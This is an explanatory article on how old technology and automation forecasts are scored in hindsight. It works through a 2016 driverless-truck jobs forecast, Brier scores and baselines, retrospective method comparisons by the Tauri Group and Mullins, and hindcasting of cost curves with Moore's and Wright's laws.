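# Which methods made automation and technology forecasts accurate in hindsight

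## What it takes to score an old forecast

Technology forecasts predict what machines will be able to do, how widely people will use them, and how they will affect jobs and output. Automation forecasts are the ones concerned with work. Governments use these forecasts to plan training, and firms use them to plan investment. The target dates of many forecasts made between the 1960s and the mid-2010s have now passed, and a small research literature compares those forecasts with what happened, partly to find out which methods deserve trust. Forecasts of advanced AI rely on many of the same methods, and most of their target dates are still ahead, so the older record helps in judging how much to trust the newer forecasts.

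The first step in scoring an old forecast is to work out what it claimed. Driverless trucks are a good first case because a well-known forecast about them had a deadline of September 2026.

### One headline, three claims

In September 2016 the Los Angeles Times ran an article on self-driving trucks, which also appeared in the trade publication Transport Topics as *Robots Could Replace 1.7 Million American Truckers in the Next Decade*. Al Goodhall, a truck driver, dated the headline to 25 September in *Beware The Robo Truckers* (2017), so its decade ended on 25 September 2026. The article makes three kinds of forecast without separating them. Its capability forecast, a claim about what a technology can do, is that trucks "without human hands at the wheel" could be on American roads. Its adoption forecast, a claim about how widely people will use the technology, is that haulage firms would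 want these trucks because drivers' pay makes up a third of costs in a $700 billion industry. Its impact forecast, a claim about what the technology will do to jobs or output, is that 1.7 million truckers could lose their work. Each forecast can come true without the next, because firms may not buy a capable machine, or may buy it without employing fewer people.

The article was right about capability. Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports that trucks using the company's self-driving system had covered more than 370,000 miles without a driver by April 2026. An observer still rode in the cab at a partner's request, though MarketBeat reported that executives stressed this person "does not operate" the vehicle. A strict scorer might have refused to call such a truck driverless. That objection no longer applied after July, two months before the deadline, when Aurora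 introduced a second generation of trucks that can run with nobody aboard, according to *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网. However, this capability covers only part of a truck driver's job. Aurora's trucks mostly drive highway routes across the southern states, while the article's main character, a driver at the Port of Long Beach, had just spent about 20 minutes maneuvering between shipping containers to attach a chassis.

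Adoption had barely begun. Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* reported that Aurora was operating 10 trucks in December 2025. The company then cut the fleet for some months to prepare for the new model, and hoped to end 2026 with more than 200 trucks. In the first quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $1 million and an operating loss of $244 million. Law and labour also slowed adoption. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reported in August that the state had issued its first permits to test autonomous trucks, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

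The headline was wrong about jobs. Its 1.7 million was the entire heavy-truck workforce: the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2015* lists 1,678,280 drivers, with the same average pay of $42,500 that the newspaper printed. The Bureau counted 1,704,520 drivers in May 2016 and 2,062,040 in May 2025 (*Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2026), a rise of 21 percent between those two counts. The 2025 count has limitations, but they don't come close to making the forecast correct. It predates the deadline by sixteen months, it leaves out the self-employed, as the earlier counts do, and it includes tow-truck drivers, whom the Bureau has added to the category since 2016, so a little of the growth comes from reclassification.

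A fall in the number of drivers would not, on its own, have shown that the forecast was right either. FreightWaves' *Up, then down* attributed flat trucking employment in the spring of 2026 to weak freight rates and rising costs. Driver numbers change for many reasons, and with at most a few dozen driverless trucks on the road, automation can hardly have been a major one. Scoring an impact forecast properly therefore requires knowing what employment would have been without the technology, which nobody can observe.

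### The kinds of forecast

Forecasters use several methods. Trend extrapolation extends a measured series, such as the cost or performance of a machine, into the future. A scenario describes how the future might unfold, with dated events. An expert panel pools the judgements of specialists; in the Delphi version, they answer anonymously, see the group's answers and revise their own. An occupation-exposure study scores each occupation by how much of its work a technology could do. An official projection is a statistical agency's estimate of future employment. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* projects that the occupation will grow by 4 percent from a 2022 base of 2,192,300 jobs.

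A scorer has to check different things in official projections, scenarios and exposure studies, so no single measure fits all three. An official projection is a number for a stated year. A scenario may contain dozens of dated events among many undated ones, and an exposure study often yields only a ranking, with no date.

### Measuring the miss

The simplest way to score a forecast of a dated event is to use a success window, the span around the forecast date within which the event counts as correctly timed. The window can be set in proportion to the horizon, the time between making the forecast and the date it is about. If the window is plus or minus 30 percent of the horizon, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 counts as correct if the event happened from 1997 to 2003, and one made in 1990 for 2020 counts as correct if the event happens from 2011 to 2029. This makes some allowance for the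 difficulty of forecasting distant dates, but it also means that a respectable success rate at long horizons can hide errors of almost a decade. A forecast also can't be marked wrong until its window has closed. In 2026, for example, the event forecast for 2020 could still happen within the window.

Timing error measures how early or late an event came, which a window does not. The signed error is the year of the event minus the year in the forecast. If two events were both forecast for 2000 and one arrived in 1995 and the other in 2005, the signed errors are −5 and +5. They average zero, so the forecaster has no bias towards expecting things too soon or too late. The absolute error ignores the sign and averages five years, so the forecaster is still not very accurate. Both errors exist only for events that have happened. A scorer who drops the other forecasts without saying so makes people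 who expected too much too early look more accurate than they were, because their forecasts of events that never came are left out.

Deadlines are hard to score because "within a decade" gives a latest date, while a timing error needs a central one. Transport Topics dates Aurora's first driverless release, for the route between Dallas and Houston, to April 2025. If the 2016 article meant 2026, the technology came a year early and the signed error is −1. If it meant "by 2026", there is no error. Anyone compiling a collection of forecasts has to choose a reading, and the choice changes the averages.

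Forecasts stated as probabilities are usually scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who put 80 percent on an event scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Scorers average this over many questions, and lower is better. Always answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.25.

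Because the errors are squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If the true chance of an event is 80 percent, a forecaster who reports 80 percent can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while one who rounds up to certainty can expect a worse 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. Understating the probability also worsens the expected score. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

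Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80 percent chance, about four in five of them occur. A useful forecaster also has to tell likely events from unlikely ones. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (October 2019), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, gave the example of a person who puts 50 percent on heads before each toss of a fair coin, making forecasts that are perfectly calibrated but worthless.

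Exposure studies usually give no date or probability to score in this way, so the test is whether exposure scores correlate with later changes in employment. The coefficient runs from −1 to +1, and it should be negative if a study's warnings were right, because occupations with higher scores would have lost more jobs, or gained fewer, than those with lower scores. Suppose three occupations have exposure scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and their employment then grows by 2, 10 and 20 percent. The rank correlation is a perfect −1, although none of the occupations shrank. Correlation can therefore support a claim about which jobs a technology affects most without showing whether it destroys any.

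### Why a hit rate needs a baseline

Getting 80 percent of forecasts right can be impressive or trivial, depending on how hard the questions were. Muehlhauser points out that a forecaster can get a high score by making easy forecasts, such as that world population will exceed 5 billion in ten years. For the same reason, a forecaster with a better Brier score on weather than another has on revolutions is not necessarily more skilled.

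To show skill, a forecast must beat a baseline, which is a simple method such as predicting no change, assuming the trend continues, or polling educated people who haven't specialized in the subject. When the possible answers are fixed in advance, the baseline can be random guessing, which is right half the time on a question with two answers and a third of the time on one with three.

Base rates, meaning how often or how fast similar things have happened before, are a harder baseline to beat than the chimp. If events of some kind happen one time in ten, always answering 10 percent earns an average Brier score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. An expert who scores 0.12 on those questions does much better than someone who always answers 50 percent and scores 0.25, but worse than someone who always answers with the base rate.

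The trucking statistics go back far enough to provide a usable baseline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2006* gives 1,673,950 drivers, so the occupation had grown by only about 3,000 a year in the decade before the headline. A 2016 forecast of "no change" would have been some 358,000 drivers too low by May 2025, and one that continued the trend would have been about 330,000 too low. Neither is a good forecast, because both missed growth of a fifth. But these forecasts required no expertise and were still far more accurate than one based on a literal reading of the headline, which would have had the occupation close to vanishing.

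### Muehlhauser's seven obstacles

Muehlhauser wanted to know how accurate forecasts over ten years or more tend to be, because the grants made by his employer, Open Philanthropy, depended on them. He searched for studies that had scored large collections of old forecasts, and Open Philanthropy commissioned a new one. His main finding was that it is difficult to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises, and he gave seven reasons.

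The most basic problem is vague wording. A forecaster in 1972 expected the concentration of carbon dioxide to reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and anyone with the measurement for 2000 can mark that right or wrong. A forecaster in 1964 expected that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Both examples come from the data behind the commissioned study. In the second, it is unclear how many services count as "many", or whether a machine that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else would qualify. If beating people at chess is enough, the forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion; on a more demanding reading, it failed. The trucking headline has the same weakness, because "could replace" is compatible with any outcome.

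Naming judges in advance partly solves the problem of vague wording. One question on the forecasting platform Metaculus asked whether certain companies would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. It named two people to settle the question and three physicists to vote if those two disagreed. The forecaster then has to predict the judges' decision as well as the physics. It is too late to name judges for forecasts from 1964, so scorers can only discard the ones they cannot interpret. The remaining forecasts probably over-represent quantities that somebody was already measuring, so a study's success rate may not hold for the forecasts it left out.

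Missing data makes more forecasts impossible to score. A 1967 forecast put the American population aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. That is precise enough to score, but the researchers found two sources for the actual figure that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. The longer a forecast's horizon, the more likely an agency is to have redefined a category or stopped counting it.

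Most old forecasts also lack a stated confidence level. If half of someone's forecasts came true, they were well calibrated if they had given each one a 50 percent chance, but overconfident if they had given each one 90 percent. Words like "possibly" and "likely" don't help much, since people use them for very different odds. Evaluators therefore can't use Brier scores or calibration for most of the historical record and have to rely on timing errors and success windows.

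Muehlhauser also found no baseline in most cases. This obstacle seems easier to overcome than the others, because a scorer can build a baseline decades later if a statistical series exists, as with the truck drivers. There is usually no such series for the first appearance of a new machine, so it is much harder to say what a naive person would have guessed.

No later effort can fix the weak incentives that many forecasters had to be accurate. Many forecasting exercises had no plan for anyone to check the answers, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent ones ever did. The exercises also seldom had people or methods compete on the same questions. Poor accuracy in such exercises may therefore reflect weak incentives, and may understate how well careful forecasters could do.

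The lack of a causal design is the most direct obstacle to comparing methods. If extrapolated trends turn out to have been more accurate than expert opinion, the method may be better, or the questions may have been easier. People extrapolate where they have data, and they have data mostly about things that change steadily. A clean test would assign methods to questions at random and wait ten years or more for the results. Muehlhauser knew of no large and varied collection of long-range forecasts that had met this standard along with the others.

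His last doubt was whether the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of expert prediction are relevant to Open Philanthropy's forecasts. The studies avoid most of the faults above by using carefully chosen questions with prepared answers and usable base rates. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote their own forecasts quickly, while filling in a grant form, and often about things with no clear precedent, so one would expect them to do worse than Tetlock's experts. But many of the staff had practised calibration and knew to start from a base rate, and some of their grants depended on stable long-run trends, which are easier to predict than the election after next.

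## Comparisons of methods across hundreds of forecasts

Between 2012 and 2018, the Tauri Group, an American firm that later became Bryce, published three rounds of work on which forecasting methods had been most accurate. Its analysts collected old forecasts, checked whether and when the predicted events had happened, and compared success rates by method. The Department of Defense commissioned the first two rounds because it wanted a benchmark for new forecasting methods. Open Philanthropy commissioned the third, which Muehlhauser found hard to learn from. The firm concluded each time that extrapolated trends had been more accurate than expert opinion. The data from the third round are detailed enough to test whether the methods were responsible for the difference in accuracy.

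*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reported the first round, which covered 310 verified forecasts. Carie Mullins, one of the paper's four authors, had already written up the second round for the Department of Defense in 2012. According to New Space Economy, a website about the space industry, the analysts reviewed 300 documents for that report and extracted 2,279 forecasts. They judged 2,092 specific enough to assess and could verify 1,055. The second round added to the first round's data, so its similar results are not independent confirmation.

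Both rounds covered only technology. For the third round, Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and verified 435. All had horizons of ten years or more, and they covered population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources as well as technology.

### How a forecast became a data point

Open Philanthropy chose the documents for the third round partly for their analytical rigour. They include United Nations and NASA reports, *Limits to Growth*, and a 1964 study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The analysts took as many forecasts as they could from each document, provided the forecast had a clear date and an identifiable method. They recorded each forecast's method, horizon, subject and type of publication, as well as where it came from and which region it was about.

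Much of the work was making vaguely worded forecasts checkable. The analysts used a fixed lexicon in which "several" meant four to ten, "soon" meant within one to five years, and "significant" growth meant more than 15 percent. They treated "will", "likely" and "probably" as predictions, and discarded forecasts that used "may" or "could" because they took these words to mean roughly even odds. They would therefore have discarded the headline that robots "could replace" 1.7 million truckers. If it had said "will", they would have dated the forecast to 2021, the middle of "the next decade", giving it a timing error of four years when measured against Aurora's first driverless run in 2025.

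Researchers then looked for at least two independent sources to show whether and when each event had happened. They accepted a single source for 67 forecasts, mostly about population, where one agency was the authority. A senior analyst reviewed every result. The researchers also rated how much interpretation each check had required, and 41 percent of the forecasts had required a moderate amount or a lot.

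A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the horizon on either side of the forecast date, or within the forecaster's own range of dates if there was one. Forecasts of events that had not happened at all counted as failures.

### The early finding: experts on whether, trends on when

Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only two, method and time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they covered shorter periods. Forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic machines were also more accurate than the rest, but the researchers could not explain why from their data.

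Their best-known conclusion is that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Expert sourcing, their term for asking specialists, produced the highest number of forecasts whose events had happened, while quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts overall. The conclusion is plausible, because specialists know which projects are feasible and who is working on them, while a measured trend gives a rate of progress that can be used to calculate a date. But it requires experts to have had the highest share of forecasts whose events happened, and they may have had the highest number simply because they made more forecasts.

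### The 2018 ranking

Mullins found broadly the same order among long-range forecasts. In the table, a quantitative trend extends a series of numbers, a qualitative trend extends a direction of development described in words, and a model calculates the future from equations linking several quantities. The last two columns leave out twelve forecasts with extreme timing errors, which Mullins excluded from the statistical tests.

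| Method | Documents | Correctly timed | Realised at any date | Average absolute timing error, if realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 3 | 38 of 80 (48%) | 67% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 1 | 15 of 37 (41%) | 69% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 5 | 41 of 109 (38%) | 59% | 5.0 years |
| Scenarios | 5 | 40 of 133 (30%) | 50% | 6.7 years |
| Expert sourcing | 2 | 10 of 61 (16%) | 33% | 10 years |

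The remaining fifteen forecasts are too few to say much about. Seven came from one document that mixed several methods, and all seven were right. The other eight drew on existing sources, and one of them was right.

Mullins compared the methods with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if both methods had the same success rate. Quantitative trends did better than expert sourcing (p = 0.0001) and scenarios (p = 0.009), with both probabilities well below the usual threshold of 0.05. The probability for quantitative trends against models is 0.10, so the data do not show that extrapolating a trend works better than building a model. Qualitative trends did significantly better than expert sourcing, but not significantly better than scenarios or models.

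### Methods tied to single documents

These probabilities were calculated as if every forecast were an independent test of its method. But forecasts from the same document share authors, data, a publication date and usually a subject, and some methods' forecasts come entirely or almost entirely from one document. Of the 61 expert forecasts, 60 come from the 1964 RAND report by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, who questioned panels of specialists. The other forecast, which failed, comes from *Global Trends 2015*, published by the US National Intelligence Council in 2000. All 37 qualitative-trend forecasts come from NASA's *A Forecast of Space Technology* (1976). The comparison between qualitative trends and experts is therefore almost entirely a comparison between one NASA report and one RAND report.

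The quantitative trend forecasts come from three documents. NASA's *Outlook for Space* got 19 of 28 forecasts right (68 percent), a UN study of urban and rural population got 17 of 40 (43 percent), and a UN study of agriculture got 2 of 10 (20 percent). The gap between the best and worst of these documents is wider than the gap between the best and worst methods in the table.

Leaving out *Outlook for Space* reduces quantitative trends to 19 of 52, or 37 percent, level with models. The lead of trends over scenarios shrinks to about six points, which chance could easily produce. Leaving out the agricultural study instead would raise quantitative trends to 51 percent. With so few documents, where trends rank depends heavily on which ones Open Philanthropy chose.

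*Outlook for Space* is also a weak basis for a ranking. The researchers needed a moderate amount of interpretation to check 79 percent of its forecasts, the highest proportion for any document, and could check none without interpretation. NASA may also have had an advantage unrelated to method, since it could help make forecasts about its own programmes come true. For example, one 1975 forecast in the collection concerned the data rate that the agency's relay satellites would reach by 2000.

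Without *Outlook for Space*, the experts' 16 percent is still far below 37 percent, and a one-sided Fisher test on those counts gives a probability of about 0.01. But this shows only that the RAND panels did badly, not that experts generally do. The panels also faced unusually hard questions. They predicted when reliable weather forecasts would be in use and when general immunisation against bacteria and viruses would be available, while the UN's demographers extended population series that change slowly.

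The RAND forecasts also had unusually long horizons. About a quarter extended more than 35 years, and all of those failed. Mullins considered excluding them as outliers but kept them because removing so many failures would unfairly favour the experts. Excluding them would have raised the experts' success rate to about 22 percent, still the lowest of the five. The scores meant to compare methods therefore also depend on which horizons are included.

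In the Tauri Group's collections, each method had its own questions. A better design would test several methods on the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares subject specialists with superforecasters (people chosen for their high accuracy in earlier tournaments) on the same questions.

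### Hard subjects and lenient ones

Economic forecasts had the lowest success rate of any subject in Mullins's collection, with 17 of 91 correct, or 19 percent. Population forecasts had the highest, at 41 percent, and technology forecasts were correct 37 percent of the time. About 53 percent of the economic forecasts used scenarios, 37 percent used models and only 10 percent used quantitative trends. Scenarios may therefore have scored poorly because they dealt with a hard subject, or their use may have lowered the success rate for economics. Mullins noted that it would take a larger sample to tell.

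A rough calculation suggests that economics is only a small part of the explanation. Suppose economic forecasts are right 19 percent of the time whatever the method. Removing them would raise the accuracy of scenarios from 30 to about 36 percent, and that of quantitative trends from 48 to about 51 percent. The gap between the two would shrink from 17 points to about 15. Economics cannot explain the experts' poor results, since none of their forecasts were about it.

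The way Mullins scored quantities may matter more. Muehlhauser objected that the study treats every forecast as a prediction of roughly when an event will first occur, which leads to some odd results. A forecast of a population's size in 2000, for instance, becomes a forecast of the year in which the population first reaches that size. Five of the twelve forecasts with extreme errors were about things that had already happened when the forecasters wrote. The RAND report predicted that the military would use a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, and the researchers matched this to the bazooka, introduced in 1942. They recognised that they had probably misunderstood the forecast, but still recorded it as a failure with an error of 42 years.

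Scoring quantities by date also makes some subjects easier to forecast than others. If a quantity grows by *g* percent a year and a forecast of its level is wrong by *e* percent, the timing error is roughly *e*/*g* years, as long as both percentages are small. A forecast made 20 years ahead has a window of six years on either side. To fall inside it, the forecast level must be within about 6 percent of the true level if the quantity grows by 1 percent a year, as many populations do, but can be wrong by a factor of almost five if the quantity grows by 30 percent a year. This larger margin for fast-moving technologies could help explain why Fye and colleagues found forecasts about computers more accurate, although it is less obvious that the margin would help forecasts about robots.

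### The division of labour did not hold up

In the 2018 data, experts had the lowest share of realised forecasts in the table, 33 percent against 67 percent for quantitative trends. This contradicts the idea that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen. Most of the expert forecasts dated from 1964, so they had more than half a century to come true.

A forecast is correctly timed if the event happens near the forecast date, so the success rate is the share of forecasts that were realised multiplied by the share of those that fell inside the time window. Excluding extreme errors, 33 percent of the experts' forecasts were realised and 53 percent of those fell inside the window, for a success rate of about 17 percent. For quantitative trends, the shares were 67 and 73 percent, for a success rate of 49 percent. Trend forecasts were thus twice as likely as expert forecasts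 to be realised, but the realised ones were only 1.4 times as likely to be on time. Most of the experts' deficit came from judging whether an event would happen, which was supposed to be their strength.

The 2013 finding may still hold for the forecasts it covered. Fye and colleagues drew on many more documents, and at shorter horizons specialists were presumably often judging projects already under way. But the rule failed for the one large expert study in the next collection, so it is not a safe guide to long-range forecasts.

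The evidence that trends are better on timing is also weaker than it looks. To compare two methods' average timing errors, Mullins calculated a range of uncertainty for each and subtracted lower end from lower end and upper end from upper end, which makes the range for the difference far too narrow. When the ranges are combined in the standard way, quantitative trends are clearly more accurate than expert sourcing, but not clearly different from scenarios, models or qualitative trends. Models had a slightly smaller average timing error than quantitative trends.

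Both the 2013 and 2018 studies also found that forecasters were as likely to expect events too late as too early. But timing errors can be measured only for forecasts that came true, and about 44 percent of the forecasts in the 2018 tests had not. The RAND panels, for example, expected too much on most questions, since two-thirds of what they predicted had not happened by the time of the study. Yet they look too cautious if judged only by the events they got right in substance, which happened about six years earlier than predicted on average.

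### The random guess

Mullins reported that every method did better than an uninformed guess, which would be right 21 percent of the time. To calculate this figure, Mullins assumed that the guesser picks a horizon at random from 1 to 36 years and that the event is equally likely to occur in any of 59 years. The 59 years are the longest horizon in the data (36 years) plus the largest timing error left after the exclusions (23 years). For a horizon of *t* years, the window covers 1 + 0.6*t* years, so the chance of success is (1 + 0.6*t*)/59. The average over all 36 horizons is about 21 percent.

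Even if one accepts that figure, the claim does not hold for experts, who scored 17 percent in this test. Mullins started by assuming that each method was at least as good as guessing, found no strong evidence against this, and concluded that all the methods were better than guessing. But a lack of strong evidence that a method is worse than guessing does not prove that it is better. The evidence does support the claim for trends, models and scenarios, whose success rates are so far above 21 percent that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

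Muehlhauser was not convinced by the random-guess baseline in either the 2013 or the 2018 study. Such a baseline needs a fixed list of possible answers, which historical long-range forecasts rarely come with. When a forecast gives the year of an invention, the scorer has to choose which years to include in the list, and the result depends on that choice.

For example, the 21 percent baseline for random guesses assumes that every event happens at some point in the 59 years. If only 56 percent of events happen, as in the data, a random guess would be right about 12 percent of the time. Mullins also gave all horizons equal weight, which lowers the baseline, because well over half of the forecasts looked more than 20 years ahead and so had wide windows. At a horizon of 25 years, the formula gives 27 percent. Experts do better than the 12 percent baseline but worse than the 27 percent one.

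### Why accuracy did not seem to fall with horizon

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that in the first round, forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded about 38 to 39 percent of the time, and those looking 11 years or more ahead succeeded 14 percent of the time. New Space Economy reports that short-term forecasts also did better in the second round. In 2018, however, Mullins found almost no difference, with success rates of 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years, and 36 percent beyond that.

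The main reason is probably that the 2018 collection has no short-range forecasts. The drop in the first round came between forecasts of up to ten years and longer ones. Mullins had 47 forecasts of exactly ten years, and the rest were longer. The first round also gives no evidence about very long horizons, because the analysts had removed forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers.

The success window widens with the horizon, which also hides some of the decline. By Mullins's own formula, a random guess succeeds 12 percent of the time at ten years and 32 percent at 30. Forecasters did nearly three times as well as a random guess at ten years but barely better than one at the longest horizons. The baseline is doubtful, but a wider window does make the task easier, so a flat success rate means forecasters did worse relative to the task's difficulty.

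The first round used the same 30 percent rule, but its long-range forecasts succeeded only 14 percent of the time, less than half as often as those in 2018. The newer collection's easier subjects cannot fully explain the difference, because its technology forecasts alone succeeded 37 percent of the time. Open Philanthropy may have picked better documents. Comparing horizons also means comparing different reports, because so many of them were about the year 2000 that a report's horizon depends on when it was written, with 33 years for one from 1967 and ten for one from 1990.

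Scoring rules can also change measured accuracy a lot. Kott and Perconti assessed 81 forecasts of military technology in 2020, most of them from the 1990s, and rated their overall accuracy as quite high. They gave partial credit and counted a forecast as correct if the technology was ready by 2020, no matter how early it had arrived.

Comparing forecasts on the same topics over several time horizons helps separate the effect of horizon from that of subject. Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts*, examined forecasts about world politics that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Accuracy fell faster on topics where expertise had given no advantage at shorter range. For instance, specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders. There may therefore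 be no single rate at which forecasts get worse with distance.

### Why nobody could predict which forecasts would succeed

Mullins used regression, a technique for estimating how much each attribute contributes to a result, to look for a formula that would estimate how wrong a new forecast will be. Such a formula should be possible if method, subject and horizon determine accuracy, but no combination of up to four variables worked. The second round had also failed to find a working formula, and according to New Space Economy, the 2012 report attributed this to chance or to an attribute the analysts had not recorded.

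Mullins, however, required a model to be statistically significant and to explain about 80 percent of the variation in timing errors, which is a very demanding standard. An attribute could explain far less than that and still have a useful effect on accuracy. Because the regressions used timing errors, they could only include events that had happened. They could not test whether method helps to predict which events will never happen, and most of the gap between trend and expert forecasts comes from those predictions.

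When Mullins plotted the forecasts' errors against their recorded attributes, the errors looked random. Knowing that a forecast is a 20-year trend extrapolation about energy, for example, is little help in estimating how far off it is likely to be.

### The forecasts that dropped out

In the second round, the analysts verified about half of the forecasts they had judged assessable. In the third, they verified 435 of 761, or 57 percent, and gave up on the rest for lack of time or reliable information. Of the 435, 152 were correct, an overall success rate of 35 percent. The rate for all 761 would be 20 percent if every unverified forecast was wrong and 63 percent if every one was right.

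The true figure is probably in the lower part of that range, because events that happen tend to leave a record, while it is harder to find a source stating that something never happened. For example, Mullins lists 38 usable forecasts from *Agriculture 2000*, a 1983 report by the Battelle Memorial Institute, an American research organisation. The report was the most successful document in the collection, but its perfect score is based on only the seven forecasts the analysts managed to verify.

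Dropping forecasts also changes the mix of forecasts in the sample. Population forecasts are relatively easy to check against official statistics, and they became the largest group in the verified sample, at 31 percent. In NASA's *A Forecast of Space Technology*, the analysts skipped most of the predictions because they appeared only in charts or used words like "may" and "could". The 41 percent success rate for qualitative trends therefore comes from a minority of the forecasts in a single report.

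## Trend extrapolation

Because trend extrapolation is a mechanical procedure, researchers can test it on many more cases than Mullins's 80 forecasts. They can check how well a rule would have worked in 1985 by applying it to the data up to that year and comparing the result with later data, even if nobody wrote down a forecast at the time.

This kind of test is called hindcasting. A researcher takes a technology's yearly costs, fits a rule to the data up to a chosen year, forecasts the later years and compares the forecasts with the real figures. The researcher then moves the chosen year forward by one and repeats the test until the data run out. If each fit uses six years of data, a 20-year series yields 105 forecasts, which look one to 14 years ahead.

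Hindcasting removes several of Muehlhauser's obstacles. The forecasts are exact numbers, the outcomes come from the same data series, and competing rules are tested on the same questions. But the researcher already knows the outcomes when choosing which technologies to study. The forecasts also overlap, so 105 of them contain much less information than 105 independent ones.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

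Gordon Moore, a former head of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" more loosely, for any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time:

*p*(*t*) = *p*(0) × e^(*μt*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the cost of one unit after *t* years, adjusted for inflation, and *μ* is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when cost is falling. If *μ* is −0.10, cost falls by about 9.5 percent a year and halves roughly every seven years.

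Wright's law, or the experience curve, goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane manufacture. Cost depends on how much of the product the industry has ever made, and falls by a fixed percentage each time that total doubles:

*p* = *a* × *x*^(*ω*)

Here *x* is cumulative production, *a* is the cost when *x* equals one, and *ω* is a negative number. Doubling *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(*ω*). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated *ω* at −0.38 for solar panels. Since 2^(−0.38) is about 0.77, the price fell about 23 percent with each doubling.

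Under Wright's law, if production causes the savings, a government can make a technology cheaper sooner by paying for more of it. This would make no difference under Moore's law, because cost falls at the same speed whatever anyone does.

Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart in practice. Sahal noticed in 1979 that if cumulative production grows at a steady rate *r*, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with *μ* = *ωr*. Solar modules fit this closely. Lafond and colleagues measured *r* at 0.318 and *ω* at −0.380, which gives *μ* = −0.121, the same value they found by measuring *μ* directly.

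### Six rules and 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues ran the first large comparison of extrapolation rules. They assembled cost and production data for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, covering 10 to 39 years each, and hindcast every series with six rules.

| Rule | What cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
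| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse than Wright, mainly at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Worse at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and time | Large, erratic errors; left out of the final ranking |

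The rules with more variables did not forecast better. Nordhaus's rule fit past data well but failed on the withheld years, the usual sign of overfitting. With few data points, an extra variable mostly picks up noise. The other five rules were similarly accurate. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between rules, so a forecaster gains more from knowing how erratic a technology's costs have been than from picking the best rule.

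Forecast errors grew with the horizon for every rule. Nagy and colleagues measured error as the gap between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. The square root of this gap rose by about 0.025 for each additional year of horizon, so the gap itself grew at an increasing rate.

Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison of Moore's law and Wright's law on 51 technologies. Forecasts based on Wright's law require a figure for future production, and the researchers used the true one, as is common in this literature. Despite this large advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better. The two laws' forecasts were mostly wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

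Moore's law, which predicts cost from time, is about as accurate as Wright's law, which predicts it from cumulative production, when production keeps growing as before. Cumulative production is a running total, so it smooths out good and bad years. For magnesium, yearly growth in output had a standard deviation of 0.63 in logarithms, but growth in the running total had one of only 0.21. A series that grows this smoothly adds little information beyond the date. Moore's law is also simpler to use, because a forecaster using Wright's law has to predict production as well. Lafond and colleagues note that an earlier test, by Alberth in 2008, found Wright's law vastly superior, but Alberth measured horizons in doublings of production instead of years.

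A near-tie also means that hindcasts cannot show whether producing more causes costs to fall. Falling costs may also increase production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

These studies are not independent, because they share an author, J. Doyne Farmer, and take most of their data from the same database at the Santa Fe Institute. Other researchers have found cases where a different rule does better. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a 2024 review, describes a test on aircraft data in which a Lotka–Volterra model, a set of equations from ecology for populations that affect each other's growth, did better than Moore's law. The review also describes a success for Moore's law in its original field. When fitted to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, it gave ranges that contained all the counts from the following four years.

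### How large an error to expect

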